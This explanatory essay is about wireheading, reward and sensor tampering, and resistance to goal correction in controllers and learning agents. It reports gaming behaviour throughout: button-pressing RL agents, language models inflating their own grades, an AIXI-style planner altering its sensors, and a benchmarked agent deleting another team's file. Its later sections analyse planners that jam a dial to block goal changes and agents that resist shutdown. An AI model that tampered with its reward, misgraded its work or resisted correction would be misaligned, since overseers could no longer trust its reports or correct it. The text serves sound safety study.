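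An unreliable trick can also defeat a soft preference. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that its lamp works, and that a broken lamp would leave the thermometer showing the true, cold temperature. The agent then predicts a warm reading with probability 0.9, which matches its preference exactly, so the risk is zero. Actually heating the room, if that works 80 per cent of the time, carries more risk than this trick but less than a trick that always works. A soft preference therefore leads the agent to heat the room only when the probabilities happen to favour it.

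Curiosity about the wrong thing doesn't prevent wireheading either. Once Nuijten and de Vries's agent understood both the heating and the trick, it would have nothing left to be curious about and would choose the perfect trick.

### Wanting the room to be warm

In the last two rows of the table, the agent's preference is about the room. The trick leaves the room cold. The softer preference gives a cold room a probability of only 0.1, so the trick's risk is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. The agent now chooses honest heating with either preference, even when heating works only half the time.

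The agent rejects a plan that leaves the thermometer stuck on "warm" only because it predicts a cold room. The ambiguity term usually penalises plans that leave the senses uninformative, but it does not penalise this one, because the stuck thermometer's reading is perfectly predictable.

The agent can make that prediction only if its model distinguishes the room's temperature from the sensor reading. If the model attributes every warm reading to a warm room, the agent will predict that the trick warms the room, and the trick's risk falls back to 0.105. Torresan and colleagues gave their agents preferences over states, but those agents observed the state directly, so sensor tampering could not arise. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* notes that preferences over hidden states are convenient when the designer knows some aspects of those states and has included them in the model.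 A heating engineer can do this for a room's temperature, but nobody has a similar model of a patient's comfort.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed much the same remedy for reward maximisers. He suggested that an agent should first infer a model of the world from its actions and observations, and then compute its utility from that model. He gave the example of his dogs, which he could not see or hear but believed were resting in the kitchen. He judged their happiness by that belief, and because he wanted them to be well, he had a reason to avoid delusions about them. Watching a film falsifies his observations, but it updates only his model of a make-believe world.

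The designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned the model, which makes the goal difficult to specify. Hibbard suggested supplying descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photograph, for the agent to match to something in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. He demonstrated the approach with examples but did not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

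*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* plays down the need for an accurate model because an agent without one has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair point about ordinary objects, but an agent could understand pistols and hair dryers well and still be wrong about its own sensors if it had seldom seen them fail.

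Everitt and colleagues examined a version of Hibbard's proposal in which the reward depends on the agent's beliefs. This version prevents input tampering only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. For example, one model might record 90 per cent confidence in a warm room as (0.9, 0.1), while a later model records it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would reward the wrong belief in the second. Some observations also have to reveal whether the task is going well, because the agent's beliefs contain only information already in its history.

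The goal must also exclude the state of the agent's sensors. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this state is part of the state of the world, so some goals about the world directly favour self-deception. For example, "the thermometer shows 20" and "the room is at 20 degrees" both describe states of the world.

A reactive controller cannot use a model to judge plans, but its designer can build a better perceptual function. If a thermostat controls the median of three thermometer readings, a lamp beside one thermometer makes almost no difference. With readings of 19, 19 and 24, it still perceives 19. Lamps beside two thermometers would distort the median, but the thermostat cannot plan for a second lamp.

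People also seem to want more than favorable perceptions. The forum post *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* asks what stops an active inference agent that wants paperclips from connecting its sensors to a simulator. It doubts that well-chosen priors are enough and suggests that conflicting preferences help. In its example, Alice wants to feel successful, so she avoids applying to a prestigious university that might reject her. If she also wants a friend to think her successful, she may apply after all, because the friend would look down on her for not trying. This works only as long as Alice cannot fool her friend. A reader replied that people simply value having their internal measures stay close to what those measures represent. That preference is about the world and its link to the senses, and it would persist even if Alice could deceive everyone.

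### Ruling out plans that distort the evidence

An agent that learns its goal from feedback also has an incentive to tamper with the feedback so that it points to an easier goal. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program that is uncertain about its goal. It assigns probability 2/3 to the theory that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to the theory that losing is worth +1. Its only other option leads to a neutral position, worth 0 on both theories.

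Without any constraint, the program's best plan is to lose and set its reward sensor to 1. It will then observe a reward of 1 for losing, infer that losing was always the aim, and rate the game a complete success.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions for which two predictions agree. One is the agent's prediction of the reward it will see. The other is the reward it should expect if the sensor is honest, given its present beliefs about the goal. Under the tampering plan, the program is certain to see a reward of 1, but it believes there is only a 1/3 chance that losing really earns 1. The predictions disagree, so the constraint rules the plan out. Losing without tampering is worth

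(2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 1 = −1/3

and the program chooses the neutral position instead.

Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent under this constraint has no incentive to tamper. In a small simulation with 20 possible states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor falsely showed the maximum reward. The constrained agent chose only from permitted states, and under most settings the sensor was accurate in all of these. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and leaves longer sequences for later work. It also assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is working properly. To arrange this, the designer needs at least a few situations in which the sensor is known to be accurate, though two were enough in the simulation.

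A controller with a fixed reference has no goal to learn, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but a planning controller could use the same kind of check. Before choosing a plan, it would compare the reading it predicts with the one an untampered thermometer would give at the predicted room temperature. For heating that works 80 per cent of the time, both predictions give "warm" a probability of 0.8. For the perfect trick, the predicted reading is certain to be warm and the untampered one certain to be cold, so the controller discards the plan. With an accurate thermometer, every plan that passes has the same risk whether the preference is about the reading or the room. The check therefore enforces the condition that *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* assumes when it treats the two versions of the theory as interchangeable.

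The full method could be applied to a care robot that learns what its patient wants from her ratings. Suppose the robot could badger her into rating every night as comfortable. It would predict a good rating with near certainty but believe that she would probably be in pain, so the constraint would exclude the plan. But if the robot's model had no variable for pressure on the patient, the robot would treat the forced rating as honest evidence that she was comfortable, and the constraint would allow the plan.

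## What experiments with bounded rewards found

Ring and Orseau's agents, which plan perfectly, have little to gain from tampering with their goal signal when they can do well by legitimate means. Most real systems learn by trial and error and may settle on a plan that isn't the best. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested such learners with a bounded reward, which caps the total an agent can receive however it behaves. The cap should have left little to gain from tampering, but agents that were able to tamper almost never learned their task.

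### Three needs and a reset button

Metoyer used two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Success earns 1 point minus a small amount for each step taken, and failure earns nothing.

Agents find it hard to learn from such a rare reward, so Metoyer added a homeostatic reward like Keramati and Gutkin's. The agent has three needs: to explore, to grasp things and to open things. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows by a small fixed amount at every step, up to a maximum of 1. In DoorKey, seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, picking something up removes the need to grasp, and opening or closing a door removes the need to open. The agent's drive is

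D = explore² + grasp² + open²

and its reward at each step is the fall in drive since the step before.

In some runs the agent could also reset all three needs to zero with one of its seven actions, which otherwise did nothing. Everitt and colleagues would class this as tampering with the reward function's input.

The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that does not build a model of the world. Each run lasted two million steps. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of its attempts over the last tenth of training.

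### Why the reward has a ceiling

The three needs start at 0.5, so the starting drive D₀ is 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. Over an attempt of T steps, the homeostatic rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

In this telescoping sum, every drive value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. Drive is never negative, so the total cannot exceed 0.75, however often the agent presses the button.

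For example, suppose the agent presses the button immediately, which gives it a reward of 0.75, and then does nothing for 16 steps while each need grows by 1/160 a step. Each need reaches 0.1 and the drive reaches 0.03, so the agent loses 0.03 by waiting. If it presses again, it gets the 0.03 back and is no better off than before it waited.

PPO also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. With this discounting, Keramati and Gutkin's formula gives the total after also subtracting any drive left at the end, and the total still cannot exceed the ceiling.

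An agent that fails the task therefore earns at most 0.75 in total. An agent that solves DoorKey in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest route, earns about 0.98 for the task alone, and more for relieving its needs on the way.

### What the agents learned

PPO can rescale its estimates of how well recent actions turned out so that they have the same spread in every batch. Metoyer trained agents in DoorKey with and without this rescaling, and with needs that grew slowly or quickly.

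| World | Growth per step | Rescaling | Solved without button | Solved with button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey as a whole, agents solved 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it.

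Unlike the rats that stimulated themselves compulsively, the agents with a button chose their actions almost at random in DoorKey. They pressed the button on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, depending on the setting, compared with 14 per cent for purely random choice. They picked up the key in most attempts but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent, and usually wandered until time had nearly run out. Their needs stayed low throughout. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum homeostatic reward.

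In one setting, DoorKey with rescaling, agents that could fill their own satisfaction signal by pressing a button did worse than agents with no such signal. Agents with only the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the homeostatic reward with slowly growing needs raised this to 20, but adding the button as well lowered it to 1.

### The best policy tampers and still solves the task

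Metoyer shows that the agents failed even though the reward favoured reaching the goal over pressing the button. A failed attempt can earn at most 0.75, so the best policy must succeed if any successful route earns more. Metoyer took 200 layouts of each world, found the shortest solution to each by computer search, and calculated what that route and a few variations would earn. Every layout had a successful route that earned more than 0.75.

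With the button available, the agent on the best of these routes pressed it once or twice and then went to the goal. In DoorKey, these routes yielded a discounted reward of at least 1.46, while the trained agents earned about 0.7. The button added little to the best score because an agent that picks up the key and opens the door relieves two of its needs anyway. On a simplified grid with slowly growing needs, pressing the button added only 0.012.

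The fault was therefore in how the agent learned. An analysis of incentives, such as Everitt and colleagues' work on tampering, shows what an agent would do if it optimised its reward perfectly. It would predict that an agent with this reward would tamper briefly and then do its task.

### Why learning failed

Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in a full attempt at DoorKey. This is enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the 0.75, so the agent can learn little from the homeostatic reward except when to press. Each press also brings a small reward immediately, and these frequent rewards may obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

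The training records are consistent with this. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with a button, typically within the first 30,000 steps. It ended up failing in 77 of those runs, and it had begun to learn the task before failing in only 7 of the 77. Most of the agents never learned to reach the goal reliably, so their failure was not a case of abandoning a learned skill.

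The button also makes the homeostatic reward a weaker guide to the goal. Without the button, an agent can relieve its need to open things only by opening a door, so the reward leads it along the route to the goal. With the button, that need is already close to zero when the agent reaches the door, so opening it earns almost no reward. This loss of guidance cannot fully explain the failures, because in KeyCorridor, agents with no homeostatic reward solved the task in all 20 runs, whereas agents with the reward and the button solved it in none. The extra rewards seem to have interfered with learning from the task reward.

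### Putting a price on the button

Metoyer then charged the agent for each press, in DoorKey with slowly growing needs and rescaling.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

On the simplified grid, the best policy doesn't press the button if the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114. At a penalty of 0.01, it presses once and then goes to the goal, but most of the learners kept pressing and failed. At 0.1, every run succeeded, though the agents learned more slowly than without a button. Metoyer had expected only 3 of the 20 runs to succeed at this penalty. Performance probably recovered because 91 random presses would lose 9.1 points, far more than the 0.75 they could earn, giving the agent a strong reason to stop pressing early in training.

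A designer has to recognise an action as tampering before penalising it, and could often remove the action instead. Penalties are therefore most useful for actions that also have a legitimate purpose, such as recalibrating a sensor.

### Repeating a rewarded action

Some agents without a button exploited the reward in another way, by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, which Metoyer calls farming. In DoorKey with rescaling, it occurred in none of the 20 runs when needs grew by 1/160 a step, in 9 at 1/40 and in 18 at 1/30. Farming was a losing strategy because it relieved one need while the other two rose almost to their maximum. In replays of runs with even faster growth, farming agents lost more than a point of homeostatic reward per attempt.

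The ceiling gave some protection against farming. When Metoyer turned rescaling off, no agent farmed the homeostatic reward. All 20 agents farmed a different reward that gave a fixed bonus for every event and had no ceiling. They picked up the key about 297 times per attempt and earned about 77 points.

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments and later grouped them into 23 hypotheses. The results did not support 9 of these, including a formula for when agents would farm and a prediction that farming would also persist in KeyCorridor. The prediction that the button would displace the task held in both worlds.

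This evidence comes from two small grid worlds and one algorithm. Metoyer kept nearly all of the algorithm's settings fixed, including one that rewards the agent for varying its actions. The failing agents acted almost at random, so changing that setting might change the result. Metoyer also calculated the best routes only after the experiments, and for an agent that knows the whole layout, whereas the learners saw only a patch of 7 by 7 squares. The learners' limited view probably doesn't matter, because agents without a button had the same view and learned to reach the goal in about 20 steps, which earns well over 0.75 in total.

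### Language models that grade themselves

Metoyer speculates that a language model could have a similar problem if its developers combined a rare task reward with a grade that the model gives itself. Africa and Ting tested a more extreme case, where the model's own grade was its entire reward. Tampering is then the best policy. If full marks always earn 1 and honest grading earns at most r, the model loses at least 1 − r each time it grades honestly. A model whose summaries deserve 0.2 loses 0.8 by grading one accurately.

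Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. The models had to judge whether a film review was positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise a news article in one sentence. An external score measured the quality of each answer, which for summaries meant overlap with a reference text. Africa and Ting compared three arrangements:

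- The external score was the reward, and the model did not grade itself.
- The model graded itself, but the external score was still the reward.
- The model graded itself, and its grade was the reward.

The effect was clearest in Llama's summaries. When Llama's own grade was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed at about 0.05. When the external score was the reward, that score was about 0.20.

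Some of the inflation was not caused by incentives. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded the external score by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, but still by about 0.55 when the grade did not count. On film reviews, the excess was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero or negative when it was not. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage inflation because honest work is less likely to be rewarded. The external score probably adds to the gap on summaries too, since even a good summary may share few words with the reference.

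Mistral still got 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may pursue good answers and high grades as two separate sources of reward. But correct answers earned no extra reward in this setup, so it is more likely that 500 rounds of training had not erased an ability Mistral already had.

Taking the grade out of the reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate the grade. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough if a model understands its situation, because it might still inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

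### A planner that changes its sensors

The learners in these experiments learned to tamper by trial and error. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) demonstrated tampering by an agent that plans. AIXIjs is a set of browser programs that approximate AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent reward-seeker. The agent searches a maze for a dispenser that gives 100 points at a time. One tile in the maze lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about 10¹⁶.

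At first the agent looks for the dispenser as usual. It plans six steps ahead, and as soon as the tile is within that range, the agent stops searching and goes straight to it. After that, every action earns the maximum reward and the agent does nothing useful.

The demonstration confirms that a planner can choose a trick it has never tried, but the size of the reward left little doubt about the outcome. The demonstration is weak evidence about how planners behave with bounded goals. With Metoyer's reward, a planner that looked far enough ahead would press the button once or twice and then walk to the goal.

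### Curiosity and the noisy television

An agent can also exploit a reward for curiosity without tampering with its sensors. The simplest version rewards the agent for its prediction errors, so that it seeks out whatever it does not yet understand. But random noise on a television is always unpredictable, so the agent keeps receiving reward for watching it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this drawback to experiments in the early 1990s.

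In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), researchers put such a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably in long enough runs. The researchers also warn that a process need not be random to have this effect, because an agent will be drawn just as strongly to anything its model is too simple to predict. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a harder version in which the agent carries the television with it and can watch at any time. A leading curiosity bonus designed to solve this problem still rewarded the agent most for watching.

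One remedy is to ignore anything that the agent cannot influence. This fails if the agent has a remote control for the television, because the picture then depends on what the agent does. Another remedy is to reward decreases in prediction error rather than the error itself. If the reward also subtracts increases in error, it telescopes as Metoyer's does, so the agent's total reward from any one source of surprise cannot exceed its initial prediction error for that source.

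Aslanides compared different kinds of curiosity by placing a source of noise next to each agent's starting position. Two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise indefinitely. An agent that sought observations likely to change its beliefs about the maze ignored the noise and explored normally.

Active inference rewards information gain, which is closer to this last kind of curiosity. Whether an active inference agent keeps watching the television depends on what it treats as a hidden state. Suppose the television shows one of eight pictures at random, and the agent's model treats the current picture as a hidden state until the agent looks. Every look then yields the same information gain of ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, so an agent with no preference about what it sees would rather watch the television than a blank wall. Nuijten and de Vries's agent is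 curious only about how the world works, so it would lose interest once it had learned that the pictures were random.

### Agents that avoid surprise

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) reversed the incentive by rewarding agents for avoiding surprise. The agent alternates between learning a statistical model of what it usually observes and adjusting its behaviour to make its observations more probable under that model. Without a task reward, agents learned to play Tetris and Doom, keep a simulated humanoid from falling and escape enemies in a maze. Adding the surprise-avoidance reward to an ordinary task reward also sped up learning.

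These results partly answer the dark room objection. In each of these worlds, an idle agent soon faces disorder, as blocks pile up, enemies attack or the humanoid topples, so the agent has to act to keep its observations familiar. Berseth and colleagues propose the method for such unstable environments, and the objection would still apply in a stable one, such as a quiet house.

### Cheating on a task and tampering with a sensor

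Agents already used for ordinary work also exploit flaws in their tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The share of runs in which an agent cheated ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

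These figures cover more than wireheading. Faisal explains that the test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The deletion did free up space, so the measurement was accurate. Tampering with the sensor would have meant falsifying the amount of free space and leaving the files alone.

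The two problems need different remedies. Protecting the gauge would not have saved the other team's file, and a more detailed goal would not stop an agent that can change the gauge's reading from doing so.

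## Whether a controller resists having its goal changed

People who find that an agent is cheating or tampering will want to correct it. They can change a wall thermostat's goal by turning the dial, and nothing in its equations counteracts the change. A controller with several layers can be corrected in more than one place, and a correction that works in one place may fail in another.

### Three places to intervene

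Suppose that a care robot keeps a bedroom warm with two loops, arranged as Powers proposed. The lower loop heats the room to whatever reference it receives. The higher loop controls the patient's comfort, which it judges by the room's temperature, and its output is the lower loop's reference. Assume that the lower loop is ideal, so the room always settles exactly at its reference. With P for the temperature that the higher loop perceives, R for its reference and K for its gain, the lower reference is K(R − P). If someone adds a correction c to that reference, the room settles at

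P = K(R − P) + c

which gives

P = (KR + c) / (1 + K)

With R at 20, K at 9 and no correction, the room is at 18 degrees. A nurse wants it 5 degrees cooler.

| What the nurse does | Room temperature |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Opens a window that would cool the room by 5 degrees | 18 |
| Subtracts 5 from the lower reference | 17.5 |
| Lowers the top reference from 20 to 15 | 13.5 |

Opening a window does little to cool the room, because the lower loop is designed to counteract it. Lowering the lower loop's reference works only slightly better. As the room cools, the higher loop raises its output from 18 to 22.5, which cancels nine tenths of the correction. Lowering the higher loop's reference meets no opposition, because both loops then work to cool the room.

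The difference grows as the higher loop's gain, K, increases. When K is 99, subtracting 5 from the lower reference cools the room by only 0.05 degrees, while subtracting 5 from the top reference cools it by 4.95 degrees.

The nurse could also lock the lower reference at 13 so that the higher loop cannot change it. The room then stays at 13, but the higher loop's output climbs to 63. If that loop also sets the reference for an electric blanket, the blanket will get very hot.

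It is often unclear which of these interventions a correction to an AI resembles. Blocking an action is like opening the window. A new instruction may change only a lower reference. Retraining could change references at any level, but nobody can yet reliably look inside a trained network and find its top reference, if it has one. Powers' Test suggests watching whether the system's output gradually rises to cancel the correction. If it does, a higher loop is probably still working towards the old goal.

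### When two controllers share a variable

If the nurse keeps adjusting the room's temperature until it reaches the level she wants, she becomes a second controller of the same variable. In a passage quoted in *Behavior*, Powers defined conflict as an encounter between two control systems that act to hold one quantity at different reference levels. Neither can remove its own error without increasing the other's. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) discusses his example of two people on opposite sides of a swinging door, each of whom feels it move the wrong way and pushes harder.

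Take the simple thermostat again, with a reference of 20 and an unheated room at 10 degrees. The nurse has her own heating and cooling unit and a reference of 16. If both have the same gain G,

p = 10 + o₁ + o₂

o₁ = G(20 − p)

o₂ = G(16 − p)

| Gain of each | Room temperature | Thermostat's output | Nurse's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17.6 | +21.8 | −14.2 |
| 99 | 18.0 | +202.0 | −194.0 |

The room needs only about 8 degrees of heating in either case, and the rest of the controllers' output cancels. With the higher gains, each controller uses more than 190 degrees of output to oppose the other. Powers said that such a pair acts like a single system with a "virtual reference level" between the two real ones. In this example, that level is 18 degrees.

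Powers also considered what happens when the outputs have a limit. Two precise controllers in conflict can then control a room worse than two less precise ones. Suppose each machine can heat or cool by at most 30 degrees. With gains of 99, both run at full power and cancel exactly whenever the room is between about 16.3 and 19.7 degrees, a range Powers called a dead zone. The room then drifts with the weather, from 17 degrees on a 17-degree day to 19 on a 19-degree day. With gains of 9, neither machine reaches its limit on those days, and the room stays within a tenth of a degree of 18.

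His human example is a man who wants to be nice and also strong and self-sufficient. When others coax him into being pleasant, he suspects manipulation and says something cutting. When he starts to defend himself, he feels remorse and softens his defense with a giggle. Most of the time he drifts between the two.

An overseer who keeps blocking an AI's actions, or reversing their effects, is in the nurse's position. The outcome may look like a reasonable compromise while the two sides work hard against each other. The correction also lasts only while the overseer keeps up the pressure. If the nurse switches off her unit when both gains are 9, the room heads for 32 degrees until the thermostat reacts, and then settles at 19. Moving a more capable AI the same distance would take more pressure. Cutting the AI's power is different because it removes the controller's output instead of opposing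 it.

Two overseers can also create a conflict inside the system they are correcting. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* describes a blindfolded boy playing "hot and cold" while two friends guide him to different balls. He can follow one friend if he can tell their voices apart, but otherwise he may reach neither ball. An AI that learns from pooled ratings could have a similar problem when the raters want different things.

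Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2022) say in *Perceptual Control Theory* that only a change at the level that sets the contradictory goals can permanently resolve a conflict. Therapists who use the theory therefore direct a patient's attention up from the two incompatible actions to the reasons for wanting each.

### Advice about controlling other people

Powers' followers have drawn practical advice from this account. The psychologists Marken and Carey (2016) want people to control what is important to themselves while controlling others as little as possible. In a review of their book *Controlling People*, Nevin (2015) lists three methods that it describes:

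- offering people what they want in return for doing what you want
- deceiving them
- overpowering them.

Anyone who uses these methods has to keep checking for compliance and is open to counter-control, in which the other person uses the arrangement for their own purposes. Nevin mentions Švejk, the hero of a Czech novel, who defeats his officers by obeying them.

Thornley and MacAskill's proposal to pay AIs for not rebelling relies on the first method. It would face the same two problems, because developers would have to check that the AI was keeping to the agreement, and the AI could use threats to get a larger payment.

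Not all followers of perceptual control theory say that controlling others is bound to fail. In Psychwire's *Understanding Perceptual Control Theory*, a specialist says this depends on whose perspective one takes and which variable one means. Nevin distinguishes arbitrary control from respectful control, which tries to accommodate other people's goals, and recommends low gain in most social dealings. For example, a diner who asks for the salt and gets no answer can ask another guest or fetch it. The diner controls getting the salt with high gain but each way of getting it with low gain.

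Flexibility about methods prevents quarrels at a dinner table, but it would be less welcome in an AI. If an overseer blocks one method and the AI calmly switches to another, it has accepted the correction of its method but kept its goal. Low gain makes an AI easier to correct only if it applies to the goal the overseer wants to change.

Designers who can set a machine's references directly have no need to bargain, deceive or push.

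### When a system would defend its top reference

In the care robot, nothing defends the top reference. A system could defend it by planning ahead or by controlling a perception of itself.

Planning is the more familiar way for a controller to come to resist a goal change. Suppose a planning thermostat keeps a room at exactly 20 degrees and predicts that someone will turn its dial to 16. If it scores future temperatures against its present reference, as in the remedy for goal tampering that Everitt and colleagues describe, each step after the change adds a squared error of 16. Jamming the dial incurs a single penalty of 50. A thermostat that plans three steps ahead predicts a total error of 48 from the change and leaves the dial alone, but one that plans four steps ahead predicts 64 and jams it.

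Whether a planner resists also depends on the size of the change. A planner that looks 20 steps ahead would jam the dial to prevent a change of 4 degrees, which would add 320 to its penalty, but not a change of 1 degree, which would add 20. Once the dial is at 19, the planner judges future outcomes against 19, so it would allow another change of 1 degree. Four small turns can therefore make a change that the planner would resist if it were made all at once. This method fails if the planner foresees the whole series. It also works on a maximiser whose score is nearly flat around its best outcome.

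A controller that plans ahead has no reason to resist a change to its goal if its model leaves out the mechanism for changing that goal. It also has no reason to resist if it judges each future moment by whatever goal it will have then, but this design can give it a reason to tamper with its own goal, for example by switching to one that is easier to meet.

A system that controls a perception of itself can defend a goal without planning. Powers, Abbott and colleagues include the self among the concepts at the top of the hierarchy, and say that the Test for the Controlled Variable can apply to someone's self-image. A crude mechanical version would be a thermostat with a second loop that senses the position of its own dial and turns it back towards 20. If that loop has a gain of 9 and someone turns the dial to 16, the dial ends up at 19.6.

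The dial is now a lower reference, and the top reference is the 20 inside the second loop. However many loops a designer stacks up, no loop defends the last reference, but anyone who wants to change it still has to find it. Which changes a person resists also depends on what their self-image contains. A person who values being steadfast may refuse to change their mind for that reason alone, while someone who values being open to criticism may welcome a correction. An AI that controlled a perception of itself as correctable would tend to oppose changes that made it less correctable.

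### Active inference and instrumental convergence

Many writers on AI risk expect agents with very different final goals to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping their goals unchanged. They call this instrumental convergence. Leventov, who defended the free energy principle against Byrnes, equates it with minimising expected free energy. He reasons that an agent should minimise this quantity over its whole lifetime, which for an AI may have no end. The total would then be infinite, but the agent could still make progress by learning to plan further ahead and carry out its plans more reliably.

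This identification is incomplete because expected free energy scores plans against any set of preferences, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about what most preferences lead to. Suppose an agent's preferences assign probability 0.99 to being off once someone has pressed its shutdown button, and it has no uncertainty about its own state. A plan to stay on has a risk of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6, and a plan to shut down has a risk of ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, so the agent minimises expected free energy by shutting down. It would resist only if its preferences, or goals that it could pursue only while running, favoured staying on.

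Leventov also doubts that active inference agents can be corrigible even in principle. A sufficiently intelligent agent could discover or read about the free energy principle and conclude that it is an active inference agent. It might then disregard whatever people tried to impose on it, because that would contradict this belief.

But an agent with new preferences is still an active inference agent, so changing its goal does not contradict its belief that it is one. Even shutting it down would not refute the theory, since proponents apply the theory to rocks too. The argument holds only if the agent has a stronger self-image, such as "I am an agent with exactly these preferences", and prefers that this remain true. In that case the resistance comes from the self-image, as with the thermostat that turns back its own dial. Leventov's worry is still reasonable for agents that pick up such preferences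 from what they read, but the theory does not imply that all active inference agents will.

He has suggested one possible safeguard, an AI that perceives the world only by talking to people. People would then be its sensors, and if its preferences were about what they told it, it would have a new reason to manipulate them.

Kapelko (2026) tries to formalize the connection in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*. The paper defines an agent by a weighted sum of curiosity, empowerment and any other goals the system has. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it later senses. For example, a robot has log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of empowerment if its four actions reliably lead to four different rooms, and none if it is switched off.

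Kapelko attributes each of six instrumental goals, including self-preservation, gathering resources and avoiding interference, to curiosity, empowerment or both. This is less informative than it looks, because empowerment is close to a definition of power and Kapelko includes it in the definition of an agent. The finding that agents seek power therefore follows almost directly from that definition. Expected free energy has terms for risk and ambiguity but no separate term for empowerment, so the result does not carry over to standard active inference agents.

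The list also omits goal preservation, which empowerment does not explain. If someone changes the robot's task from cleaning to cooking, the robot can still reach the same four rooms, so its empowerment is still 2 bits. An agent that pursued only empowerment would resist being switched off, but not being given a new task.

Kapelko also argues that agency is likely to emerge in large models, because the function that defines it is smooth and networks learn smooth functions quickly. But many functions unrelated to agency are also smooth, and the argument does not show that training would favour this one. Kapelko concedes that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

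### How strong is the case for power-seeking?

Philosophers have recently questioned the same step for maximisers. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

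Thorstad gives the example of money. It would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and he finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. Misalignment alone is not enough, since an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly a threat. Supporting the third claim requires showing that AIs will give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or care about something else enough to outweigh it.

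He is less convincing when he argues that language models understand morality too well for this. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and explained why. A good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent will do during a long task. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, sometimes lost track of a written target within a hundred steps.

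Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the idea that they will. He models an agent that maximises expected utility in a tree of choices, and represents ignorance about its goals by drawing its utility function at random. He shows that power, on several definitions, is then a convergent goal. But the agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing its goals. If one door leads to tea, coffee or milk and another only to tea or coffee, no agent does worse by taking the first, as long as the choice itself has no downside. If one leads to tea or coffee and the other to milk or juice, an observer can't rank the doors without knowing which drinks the agent likes. Tarsney thinks convergence will predict behaviour better for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that power would let them reach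 almost any outcome.

Neither paper deals with controllers, but the distinction between gathering power and guarding a goal matters for controllers too. Suppose a planning thermostat keeps a room within about a tenth of a degree of 20, with an expected squared error of 0.01 per step. More power could reduce that error by at most 0.01. Letting someone turn the dial to 16 would increase the error, measured against the original goal of 20, by about 16 per step, which is 1,600 times as much. A reachable goal therefore reduces the incentive to gather power but leaves most of the incentive to prevent a change of goal.

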